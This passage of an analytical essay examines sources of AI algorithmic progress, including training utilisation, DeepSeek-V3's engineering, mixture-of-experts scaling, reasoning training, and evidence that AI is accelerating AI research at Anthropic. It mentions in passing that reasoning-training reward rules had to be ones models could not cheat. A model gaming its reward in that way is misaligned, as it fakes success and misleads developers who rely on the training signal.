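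Outsiders often have to guess utilisation. To estimate what some Chinese labs spent on training, Epoch AI assumes it was 15–35%, a range that changes the estimated cost by a factor of 2.3.

### Splitting a model across thousands of chips

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone fill more than ten of them, and training needs several times more space for other data.

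Meta's engineers therefore divided the work in several ways at once. They split the model's layers into 16 stages that pass results along like an assembly line (pipeline parallelism), and spread each stage's tables of numbers over eight chips (tensor parallelism). Each copy of the model used 128 chips. They ran 128 copies on different text and combined the copies' adjustments after every step (data parallelism). Late in training, when the texts grew to 128,000 tokens, they also divided each text into segments (context parallelism).

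The way training is split across chips, called the layout, has a large effect on speed. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) compares many layouts for training the same 13-billion-parameter model on 64 chips. The best reached 63% utilisation and took 35 seconds per training step, while the worst reached 35% and took 62 seconds. Several other layouts ran out of memory. Engineers can test such improvements without training a whole model, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that the tests need many chips.

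Large runs also break down often. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, and attributed most of those to hardware. All the chips work in step, so one failure can stop the whole job. Meta still kept the run doing useful training more than 90% of the time, so it lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would fail about every half hour. Even with Meta's recovery time, such a run could lose more than half of each day.

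### Faster arithmetic

FlashAttention saves time by calculating attention scores in blocks small enough to stay in a chip's fast memory. Its 2–4× speed-up applies only to attention, so a whole training run gains less. For example, if attention takes half of a run's time and becomes three times faster, the run takes two-thirds as long. In the experiments for *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, FlashAttention cut total training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, which are speed-ups of 1.3× and 1.5×.

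Lower-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits. A FLOP count treats an 8-bit multiplication like a 16-bit one, although chips built for 8-bit arithmetic can in theory do the 8-bit one twice as fast, and the numbers take half the memory. But eight bits can represent only 256 different values. Software scales a table of numbers so that the largest one fits, and a single outlier can then cause the small ones to be rounded to the same value.

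The Chinese company DeepSeek solved this problem for its V3 model, released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its engineers scaled the model's internal signals in groups of 128 numbers, so that an outlier affects only its own group. They also found that the chips kept too few digits when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. To fix this, they moved the running totals to 32-bit arithmetic at regular intervals. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

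### Attention for long texts

When a transformer writes text, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. For Llama 3.1 405B, this store takes about 516 kilobytes per token, or 66 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens. The model runs 128 attention calculations in parallel in each layer, and groups of 16 share one set of keys and values. Without this sharing, the same text would need more than 1,000 gigabytes.

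Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, shares one set of stored keys and values among all the attention heads. In its original tests it made text generation 12 times faster but left training speed almost unchanged, and the model's predictions became slightly worse. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead stores a compressed summary that the network learns to use. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the storage at 70 kilobytes per token. Raschka, who writes explanations of language-model design, describes the method as harder to implement than sharing but better at preserving quality for the same saving in memory.

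Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* notes that latent attention takes more arithmetic when the model generates text. Judged by FLOP count, it would therefore look like a step backwards. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes considers the methods that make it practical for models to handle long texts very important, but he could not find a way to quantify them.

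### Amodei's compute multipliers

People inside the labs do include such gains when they estimate progress. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei called improvements "compute multipliers". With a 2× multiplier, a company pays $5 million for a result that used to cost $10 million. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds many multipliers of about 1.2×, some of about 2× and occasionally one of about 10×. He guessed that progress adds up to perhaps 4× a year. One 2× improvement and four of 1.2× would produce that rate if their gains did not overlap, unlike those of the refinements tested by Gundlach and colleagues.

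Byrnes finds progress of 4× a year hard to believe. It would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, and he thinks Amodei's words imply at least 3,000×. He suspects double counting. In his example, a company doubles its chips from 10,000 to 20,000, and its utilisation drops and then recovers.

| Stage | Chips | Utilisation | Equivalent chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
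| After the purchase | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| After the engineers' fix | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

Suppose new chips and an engineering fix together double a company's useful compute. An analyst who records 2× for the chips and another 1.5× for the fix will count the fix twice and report a threefold gain. The same double counting can happen when a new chip supports lower precision and engineers adapt the training method to it, because the gain can appear under both hardware and algorithms.

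The best reply is that Amodei measures progress in dollars and says that new hardware shifts the curve in the same way. On that reading, the 4× already includes cheaper hardware, so multiplying it by the growth in FLOP is a mistake. Suppose a lab doubles its spending and each dollar buys 1.3× as much compute, so its FLOP rises 2.6×. Multiplying 4× by the growth in spending gives 8×, but multiplying it by the growth in FLOP gives 10.4×, which counts the cheaper hardware twice.

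This reply applies to the new chip but not to the company in the table. The company's spending on chips also doubled, so its cost per useful operation ended where it started. The engineers' 1.5× is a gain only relative to the slump that the purchase caused.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Amodei gave 4× a year as the current rate, not the rate throughout. Amodei put the earlier rate at 1.68× a year, which matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found in image recognition. If cheaper hardware accounts for 1.3× of the 4×, methods were improving about 3.1× a year. If the rate climbed steadily from 1.68× to 3.1× over seven years, the total gain is about 300×. That is a tenth of the total Byrnes objected to, and about three times the gain he accepts for nanochat. Byrnes conceded the point about wording but doubted that progress had sped up much, since there were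 presumably more easy improvements to find in 2020.

### DeepSeek-V3 against Llama

DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many, and V3 performed as well or better on many benchmarks. DeepSeek also had worse chips, H800s, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. They have the same computing power as the H100 but less than half the bandwidth between chips in the same machine. Andrej Karpathy called the result an impressive display of research and engineering under constraints, provided that the model held up in further tests.

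Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* calls chip-hours "the raw measure of infrastructure efficiency", but the published figures show that in this case they mostly measure something else.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 2,448 billion | 250 billion | 9.8 |
| Training tokens | about 15 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.0 |
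| Useful operations per chip per second | about 330 trillion | about 370 trillion | 0.9 |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million | 11.1 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the first row. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. Its chips were only about 11% more productive than Meta's, despite the 8-bit arithmetic.

That small difference doesn't show how much work was involved, because mixture-of-experts models are hard to run efficiently. V3 sends each token to eight experts, most of which are on other chips. Epoch AI calculates that sending this data one way would take about 11 days over the whole training run on the slower network connections. The return trip and the backward pass, which computes the model's adjustments, multiply that several times, so communication alone could have taken longer than the 55-day run.

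DeepSeek's engineers restricted each token to experts on at most four machines, and sent one copy of the token to each machine instead of each expert. They also wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which lets chips exchange data for one batch while they calculate on another. Communication took about as long as calculation, so overlapping the two saved up to half the training time.

The next table lists the main changes in V3 and where they came from.

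| Change | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Cuts operations per token | Old idea, already in use in large models; DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous |
| Multi-head latent attention | Shrinks the memory needed for long texts | DeepSeek's previous model, V2 |
| Load balancing with an adjustable bias | Keeps experts equally busy without a training penalty that harms the model | New from DeepSeek |
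| 8-bit training | Speeds up arithmetic and saves memory | Known technique; first published use at this scale |
| DualPipe | Hides communication time | Extends earlier pipeline schedules |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict two tokens ahead | Adapted from other researchers' work |

Latent attention is DeepSeek's clearest conceptual innovation, and load balancing is arguably a small one. Neither explains much of the gap in chip-hours, since latent attention mainly saves memory when the model generates text. Mixture of experts does explain the gap, but that idea was already years old. DeepSeek's achievement was to get most of the method's theoretical saving on chips poorly suited to it. Amodei similarly described the innovations as genuine but "mostly focused on engineering efficiency".

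Comparing V3 with Llama also makes DeepSeek look further ahead than it was. Amodei instead compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9–12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. He estimated that the usual trend would have made an equally good model 3–4 times cheaper by then, and that V3 was about 2× worse, so a cost 8 times lower would have been normal. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down V3. But Epoch AI also guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading US labs in software efficiency.

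The 2.788 million hours cover only the final run and, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, exclude earlier research and experiments. The policy analyst Gregory Allen, in testimony to Congress, put the number of those experiments in the hundreds. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 chips of this generation, for trading and running models as well as for research. The final run used 2,048 of them. Hours are a reasonable measure of the cost of repeating a training method, but they leave out the cost of developing it.

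### Does this kind of progress have a ceiling?

Byrnes thinks engineering gains on fixed hardware are limited. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and a number cannot take up less than one bit. He guesses engineers could make a hasty first version of the code 20 times faster, and still find a further speedup of about 3× many months later. He does not believe they could keep making it 10 times faster every two years. A lab at 40% utilisation can gain at most 2.5× by raising it, which is eight months of progress at Amodei's rate.

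Published figures fit this view. A commenter on Byrnes's essay listed utilisation of 30% for Megatron-LM on a single chip in 2019, 46% for PaLM on about 6,000 chips in 2022, 55% for MegaScale on 12,000 in 2024, and 39% for Llama 4 on 32,000 in 2025. There is no upward trend, and some of the variation probably comes from differences in counting methods. Epoch AI puts V3's utilisation at 23% and Zhao and colleagues put it at 39–44%, largely because Epoch AI uses the chips' 8-bit peak as the baseline and Zhao and colleagues use the 16-bit peak.

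Engineers kept utilisation flat while the number of chips grew from one to 32,000. Each increase adds communication and failures, so without new engineering the extra chips would have done less and less useful work. The usual accounts attribute the whole growth in training compute to spending on chips, although engineers made much of that compute usable. Nobody has published an estimate of how far utilisation would have fallen without this work.

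The evidence therefore suggests that systems engineering mainly keeps scaling possible. It also produces large one-off gains whenever the hardware or model design changes, which keeps happening as new chips support lower precision and new designs bring new bottlenecks. Sometimes it determines which ideas are worth using. Without a way to overlap communication with computation, DeepSeek-V3's design would have lost much of its advantage over a conventional transformer. A FLOP count would have missed this loss, because the design would still have used a tenth as many FLOPs per token.

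## Do reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models fit the same pattern?

The evidence that a few changes produced most of the gain, and that these changes helped more as compute grew, ends in early 2023. Since then, leading developers have widely adopted mixture-of-experts networks and trained models to reason at length before answering. If the pattern is general, these newer changes should also help labs with more compute the most.

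### How a mixture of experts saves compute

In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through attention and then a feed-forward layer, which holds most of the parameters and does most of the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that layer with many networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but hardly changes the arithmetic per token. DeepSeekMoE, for example, has 16 billion parameters, uses 2.8 billion of them on each token, and performs about as well as an ordinary transformer with 7 billion.

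Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. Noam Shazeer and colleagues applied the idea to language modelling in 2017, in a network of LSTMs, and it moved to transformers the following year. Much of the later work dealt with practical problems, such as unstable training and routers that overload some experts while leaving others idle. In 2025, Tian, Chen and colleagues called it a dominant design for large language models in *Towards Greater Leverage*.

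### Is the gain 2×, 7× or 20×?

Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts models with a gain of 2× at every scale. They took this figure from earlier comparisons, including one on image recognition that found slightly less than 2×, and left a dedicated scaling study to future work.

In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as models grow, and concluded that dense models would outperform them beyond a certain size. But they trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which is too little text for the largest ones. When Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues varied the amount of text and also tried smaller experts in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), the trend reversed. They estimated that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute,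 and that this factor exceeds 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP.

These figures rely on a fitted formula. The largest model in the experiments had 3.7 billion parameters, with about one in 64 active on each token, so by the usual rule its training took at most about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. The 20× estimate is for a training run just above that size, and the 40× estimate is for one more than 100,000 times larger.

Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models and estimated a smaller gain of a little over 7× at 10^22 FLOP for a design with about 3% of its experts active. To test the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss. I don't think the match is perfect evidence, because both models were far smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends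 for that much text.

The test still supports 7× more strongly than Krajewski and colleagues' evidence supports 20×, because the test compares two trained models at a realistic scale.

The next table replaces the 2× in Gundlach and colleagues' account with each of these estimates. The last row uses 26×, which Krajewski and colleagues' two figures imply at about 10^22 FLOP.

| Gain credited to mixture of experts | Total gain over the LSTM | Transformer's share (log scale) | Mixture of experts' share |
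|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3,360× | 72% | 9% |
| 7× | about 11,800× | 63% | 21% |
| 26× | about 44,000× | 55% | 30% |

The transformer remains the largest item in every row. The last total is twice the 22,000× to be explained, but the recipe with small experts dates from 2024, so it can't have contributed to earlier progress. The larger figures describe the gains now available from the method.

Both scaling studies found that the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute, but it may grow slowly. If it rises from 20× to 40× over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, it grows about 15% with each tenfold increase, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase. With compute budgets growing 4.1× a year, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense transformers would grow by about 9% a year. On these numbers, the method gives a large gain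 at any budget, and that gain increases a little with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) similarly distinguishes adding experts to shift the scaling curve from changing its slope.

### Learning from checked answers

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result or code that must pass tests. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

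DeepSeek started from its pretrained V3 model and had it attempt each question 16 times. A program rewarded correct answers (and correct formatting), and the training algorithm compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each earning 1 point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason.

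Over about 10,000 training rounds, the share of problems the model solved on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. Asking an ordinary model the same question many times does not have this effect. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem from OpenAI's GPT-4o, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

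### A tenfold gain with a cost for every answer

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the value of this change in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of ordinary models to their benchmark scores. They then took the compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute of the model that the reasoning model was probably built from. For example, if GPT-4o scored 50%, o1 scored 75%, and the curve reached 75% at ten times GPT-4o's compute, the gain would be 10×.

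The estimate for o1 was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. A comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude gave a central estimate of about 10×, with a range of 1× to 100×. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Outsiders have to guess which model each reasoning model was built from, and the curve is based on few data points. The estimate also ignores other improvements in pretraining, which could make the true gain larger. It applies to tests with checkable answers. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on a creative writing test barely rose.

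The gain also depends on using more compute for every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2–3 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10–20, for a total of 20–60 times as many. By the Chinchilla rule, a model pretrained with ten times the compute would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token would take about 3.2 times as much compute. Reasoning therefore saves a great deal of training compute, but each answer uses roughly 6 to 19 times as much compute as one from the larger model it is supposed to equal.

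Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to longer thinking. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used the same data but attributed most of the gain to longer thinking. They disagree partly because they define the training gain differently. The newer Claude writes longer answers even without extended thinking. Ho and Berg count any benefit from those longer answers as part of the training gain, while Ord compares the models at the same length.

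Ord also found that scaling up reinforcement learning improves performance slowly. In OpenAI's published charts, using 100 times more compute to answer raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same improvement takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Labs could scale up reinforcement learning this much only because they started from almost nothing. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before scaling up became much harder.

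### Does reasoning training need a large model?

DeepSeek first tried its method on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. The method worked once DeepSeek switched to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters.

The formula above suggests a reason. If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 1% the chance is 15%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. A weak model therefore learns little from hard problems.

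But this is a limit on ability, and size is only one source of ability. In DeepSeek's tests, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths reached 22.3% on the AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists another model of that size, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, at 56.4%, above the 47.0% that DeepSeek reached with a 32-billion-parameter model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a 0.8-billion-parameter model roughly tripled its score at answering questions with a search tool, from 9% to between 27% and 31%. Some of the ability of recent small models may come from pretraining on text that larger reasoning models wrote. DeepSeek chose a maths model from August 2024 for its test to rule that out.

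The best evidence that the gain from reinforcement learning depends on scale comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score by a roughly constant amount, and that amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text also improved faster during reinforcement learning after longer pretraining.

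If reinforcement learning mostly selects among strategies a model already has, we would expect the gain to depend on pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after training on maths. The number of distinct strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and only 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from 16 attempts by the original. Some of those strategies may have been in the original model's repertoire but too rare to appear in 16 attempts. Shen and colleagues found more mixed results. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before.

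None of this work plots compute-equivalent gain against compute, as was done for the transformer. To do so, researchers would have to vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together at many sizes, which Shen and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive for frontier language models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning alone for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), and wrote that the field had no predictive methods comparable to those for pretraining.

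It is also unclear what to measure. Loss is unsuitable, because reinforcement learning does not train a model to predict ordinary text. Forethought points out that the main benefit is probably better performance on tasks unlike those in training, and that there is no agreed test of this. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, counts reasoning training among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". Forethought thinks the gain probably grows with scale, but says the evidence is only suggestive.

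### Idea, engineering or scale?

By 2022, researchers had published all the main ideas behind reasoning training. They knew that asking a model to write out its steps improved its answers, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make models follow instructions, with rewards from a network trained on human preferences. Reasoning training replaced that network with a program that checks answers, which is harder to exploit, and let the chains of thought grow very long. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), some researchers noted that people had tried similar approaches two years earlier with far worse results, presumably because the pretrained models were weaker.

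Rival labs caught up quickly. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1, and reports that it had tested the method on a small model before o1 came out. Dozens of groups tried to reproduce R1 within about three months of its release. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that the reinforcement learning for R1 cost about $1 million, while leading labs often spend tens of millions of dollars pretraining a model.

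Reasoning training therefore looks like a modest conceptual innovation. Tuning pretraining would not have produced it, but several groups had the parts, and at least two combined them at about the same time. Engineers had to find reward rules the model could not cheat and settings that kept training stable. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, which failed. Scale mattered mostly through pretraining, since DeepSeek got nothing from training its small models this way and a great deal from training its large one. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, calls the switch to checkable rewards the main truly algorithmic improvement of recent years, though he adds that it depends vitally on the datasets.

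### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He expected another age of research from 2026. He predicted that scaling models up another 100-fold would make a difference but would not transform what they can do.

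The first two periods fit the record fairly well. The transformer dates from 2017. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a million-fold increase in pretraining compute, with little change in method.

Reasoning models fit the pattern badly, because they arrived in the middle of the supposed age of scaling. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that its index of capabilities rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, which roughly coincides with the arrival of these models. Growth in pretraining had slowed. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 even used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Labs kept scaling, but they applied the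 extra compute to the new method. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* reports that OpenAI trained o3 with ten times o1's compute only four months after o1.

Sutskever's prediction about another 100-fold increase cannot be tested yet. At Epoch AI's estimate of 5× a year for frontier models, that increase would take almost three years, until late 2028. But progress in the first year points against the prediction. In the discussion that Patel hosted in September 2026, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said the current recipe was still the transformer plus reinforcement learning. Models built with that recipe have gone on to solve hard mathematical problems, and by November Patel was comparing their effect on mathematics to an avalanche.

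Sutskever also thought models generalise poorly, which would explain why high benchmark scores did not translate into useful work. Millidge said in the same discussion that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice, although he could imagine a lasting gap between benchmarks and the real world. John Schulman thought models still had worse judgement than people and could not check their own work well enough, so writing far more code did not make researchers 100 times more productive.

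It is harder to tell what drove the gains in the 2026 models, because labs have had more compute, more reinforcement learning, better data and possibly new unpublished methods, and outsiders can't separate their effects. If unpublished ideas produced much of the improvement, Sutskever could be right that research matters more again and still have underestimated how far the existing recipe would go.

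## If progress was mostly scale and engineering, would automated coders be enough?

Jack Clark turns his account of the field's history into a forecast. If AI research is mostly a loop of scaling a system up, fixing what breaks and scaling up again, AI systems that program well could keep improving AI without having original ideas. The argument has three premises:

1. Past progress came mostly from that loop.
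2. AI systems can run the loop now, or soon will.
3. The rare ideas that come from outside the loop are either unnecessary for further progress or easy to find by searching.

Automated coders are AI systems that can do all the programming in AI research, whether or not they can choose what to work on. Whether they would be enough depends on the goal, which could be to keep AI improving at some pace, to match the recent pace without human researchers, or to speed up progress without more chips. Clark is confident only that they could achieve the first.

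### Programmers can't supply the chips

Scale and engineering have different implications for automation, though people often group them together as the alternative to new ideas. An automated coder can stop a training run from crashing, but it can't pay for a data centre. If past gains came mainly from bigger budgets, automating programmers doesn't affect the main cause of progress.

If, as quoted earlier, training compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. If training compute stopped growing, methods would have to improve 15× a year to maintain that pace, which is about 2.5 times their 3× rate on a logarithmic scale.

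Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar calculation in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. He expects that once AI systems match the top human experts at AI research, they could produce four or five years of AI progress in one year. Since the supply of chips would not grow nearly as fast, he thinks five years of progress would require about eight years' worth of improvements in methods.

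Going from five years to eight implies that methods produced about 62% of past progress. If their share was 41%, as the 2024 estimate from Ho and colleagues implies, five years of overall progress would take about 12 years' worth of progress in methods. Anson Ho's 80% interval for the rate of progress in methods gives a range of 7 to 17 years. Automated researchers working without additional compute would have to improve methods more if compute accounted for a larger share of past progress.

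### What tests of the loop measure

The clearest evidence that AI systems can do the engineering comes from a task that Anthropic sets its models. The model receives a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and has to make it run as fast as possible. Clark reports average speed-ups of 2.9× in May 2025, 16.5× in November, 30× in February 2026 and 52× in April. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

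The task measures pure engineering, since someone else has chosen the goal and the score is the program's running time. The starting code also has far more waste than a lab's own training code, which experts have already tuned. A 52× speed-up on this task is therefore strong evidence of skill but weak evidence of how much faster real training could become.

PostTrainBench tests a less mechanical part of the loop. An agent receives a small open model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and has to train it further to raise its score on one benchmark, such as a test of maths or medical knowledge. In April 2026, the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the developers' released versions of the models. The comparison isn't quite even, because the developers' skilled teams were building general-purpose models, while each agent could concentrate on a single benchmark.

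Clark gives other results for routine parts of research. On CORE-Bench, where an agent reruns the code behind a published paper and answers questions about the results, the top score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, it rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Labs have released several stronger models since the spring, so all these figures probably understate what AI systems can do now.

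In each of these tests, people chose the problem and the measure of success. An Anthropic project on supervising AI systems came closer to open-ended research, but a human researcher still gave the team of agents a direction. The agents beat Anthropic's baseline, but their method did not carry over to a production model. Clark thinks AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but he is unsure how much of AI research it can automate.

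### How much of the work AI leads

Some evidence comes from real research inside the labs instead of tests. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and people still supervised the work.

Claude can lead a given share of the work without causing the same share of progress. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, since the other 74% would still take 74% of the original time. The 26% figure also doesn't show who decided the work was worth doing.

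*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and come close to full automation by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Todd's projection assumes that the remaining work resembles the work Claude took over first. Labs have good reason to hand over the easiest work first, so progress on the last quarter could be much slower than on the first.

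### Did progress really double?

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

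METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9× the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. Different analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4×. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

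Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this study. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The result also concerns people working with AI. It supports the claim that AI systems can do much of the loop, since a lab whose programmers have excellent AI assistance seems to have sped up, but it doesn't show what would happen without human researchers. Lambert (2026) had made a similar distinction in March in *Lossy self-improvement*. He thought superhuman coding assistants were making the hard problems of scaling approachable and expected at least a year of rapid progress, but he did not expect AI to take off on its own.

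Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice its earlier rate. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

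### The labour behind a doubling

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Effective compute grows through both more chips and better methods, so if chip growth stays the same, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total growth rate. If methods normally supply a share *m* of the growth, they must supply 1 + *m* times the normal total to double it, which means improving 1 + 1/*m* times as fast. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times fits a share between a half and two-thirds. With a share of 41%, methods must improve about 3.4 times as fast.

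Better methods require compute to test ideas as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, doubling labour alone multiplies the rate of discovery by only √2, so Cotra squares the speed-up needed in methods to get the speed-up needed in labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3 times for methods, which gives 4 to 9 times for labour. She raises this to roughly 10 times today, because each new improvement takes more work once months of faster progress have used up the easy ones.

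Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to this estimate. Cotra compares the effect to a time warp in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. A tenfold speed-up would require much more than Claude leading a quarter of the work. Even if that quarter took no time, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast as before.

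METR guesses that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up today, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. But labs also use compute for experiments, and that could have grown too.

That is the objection in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI made researchers much more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

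software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

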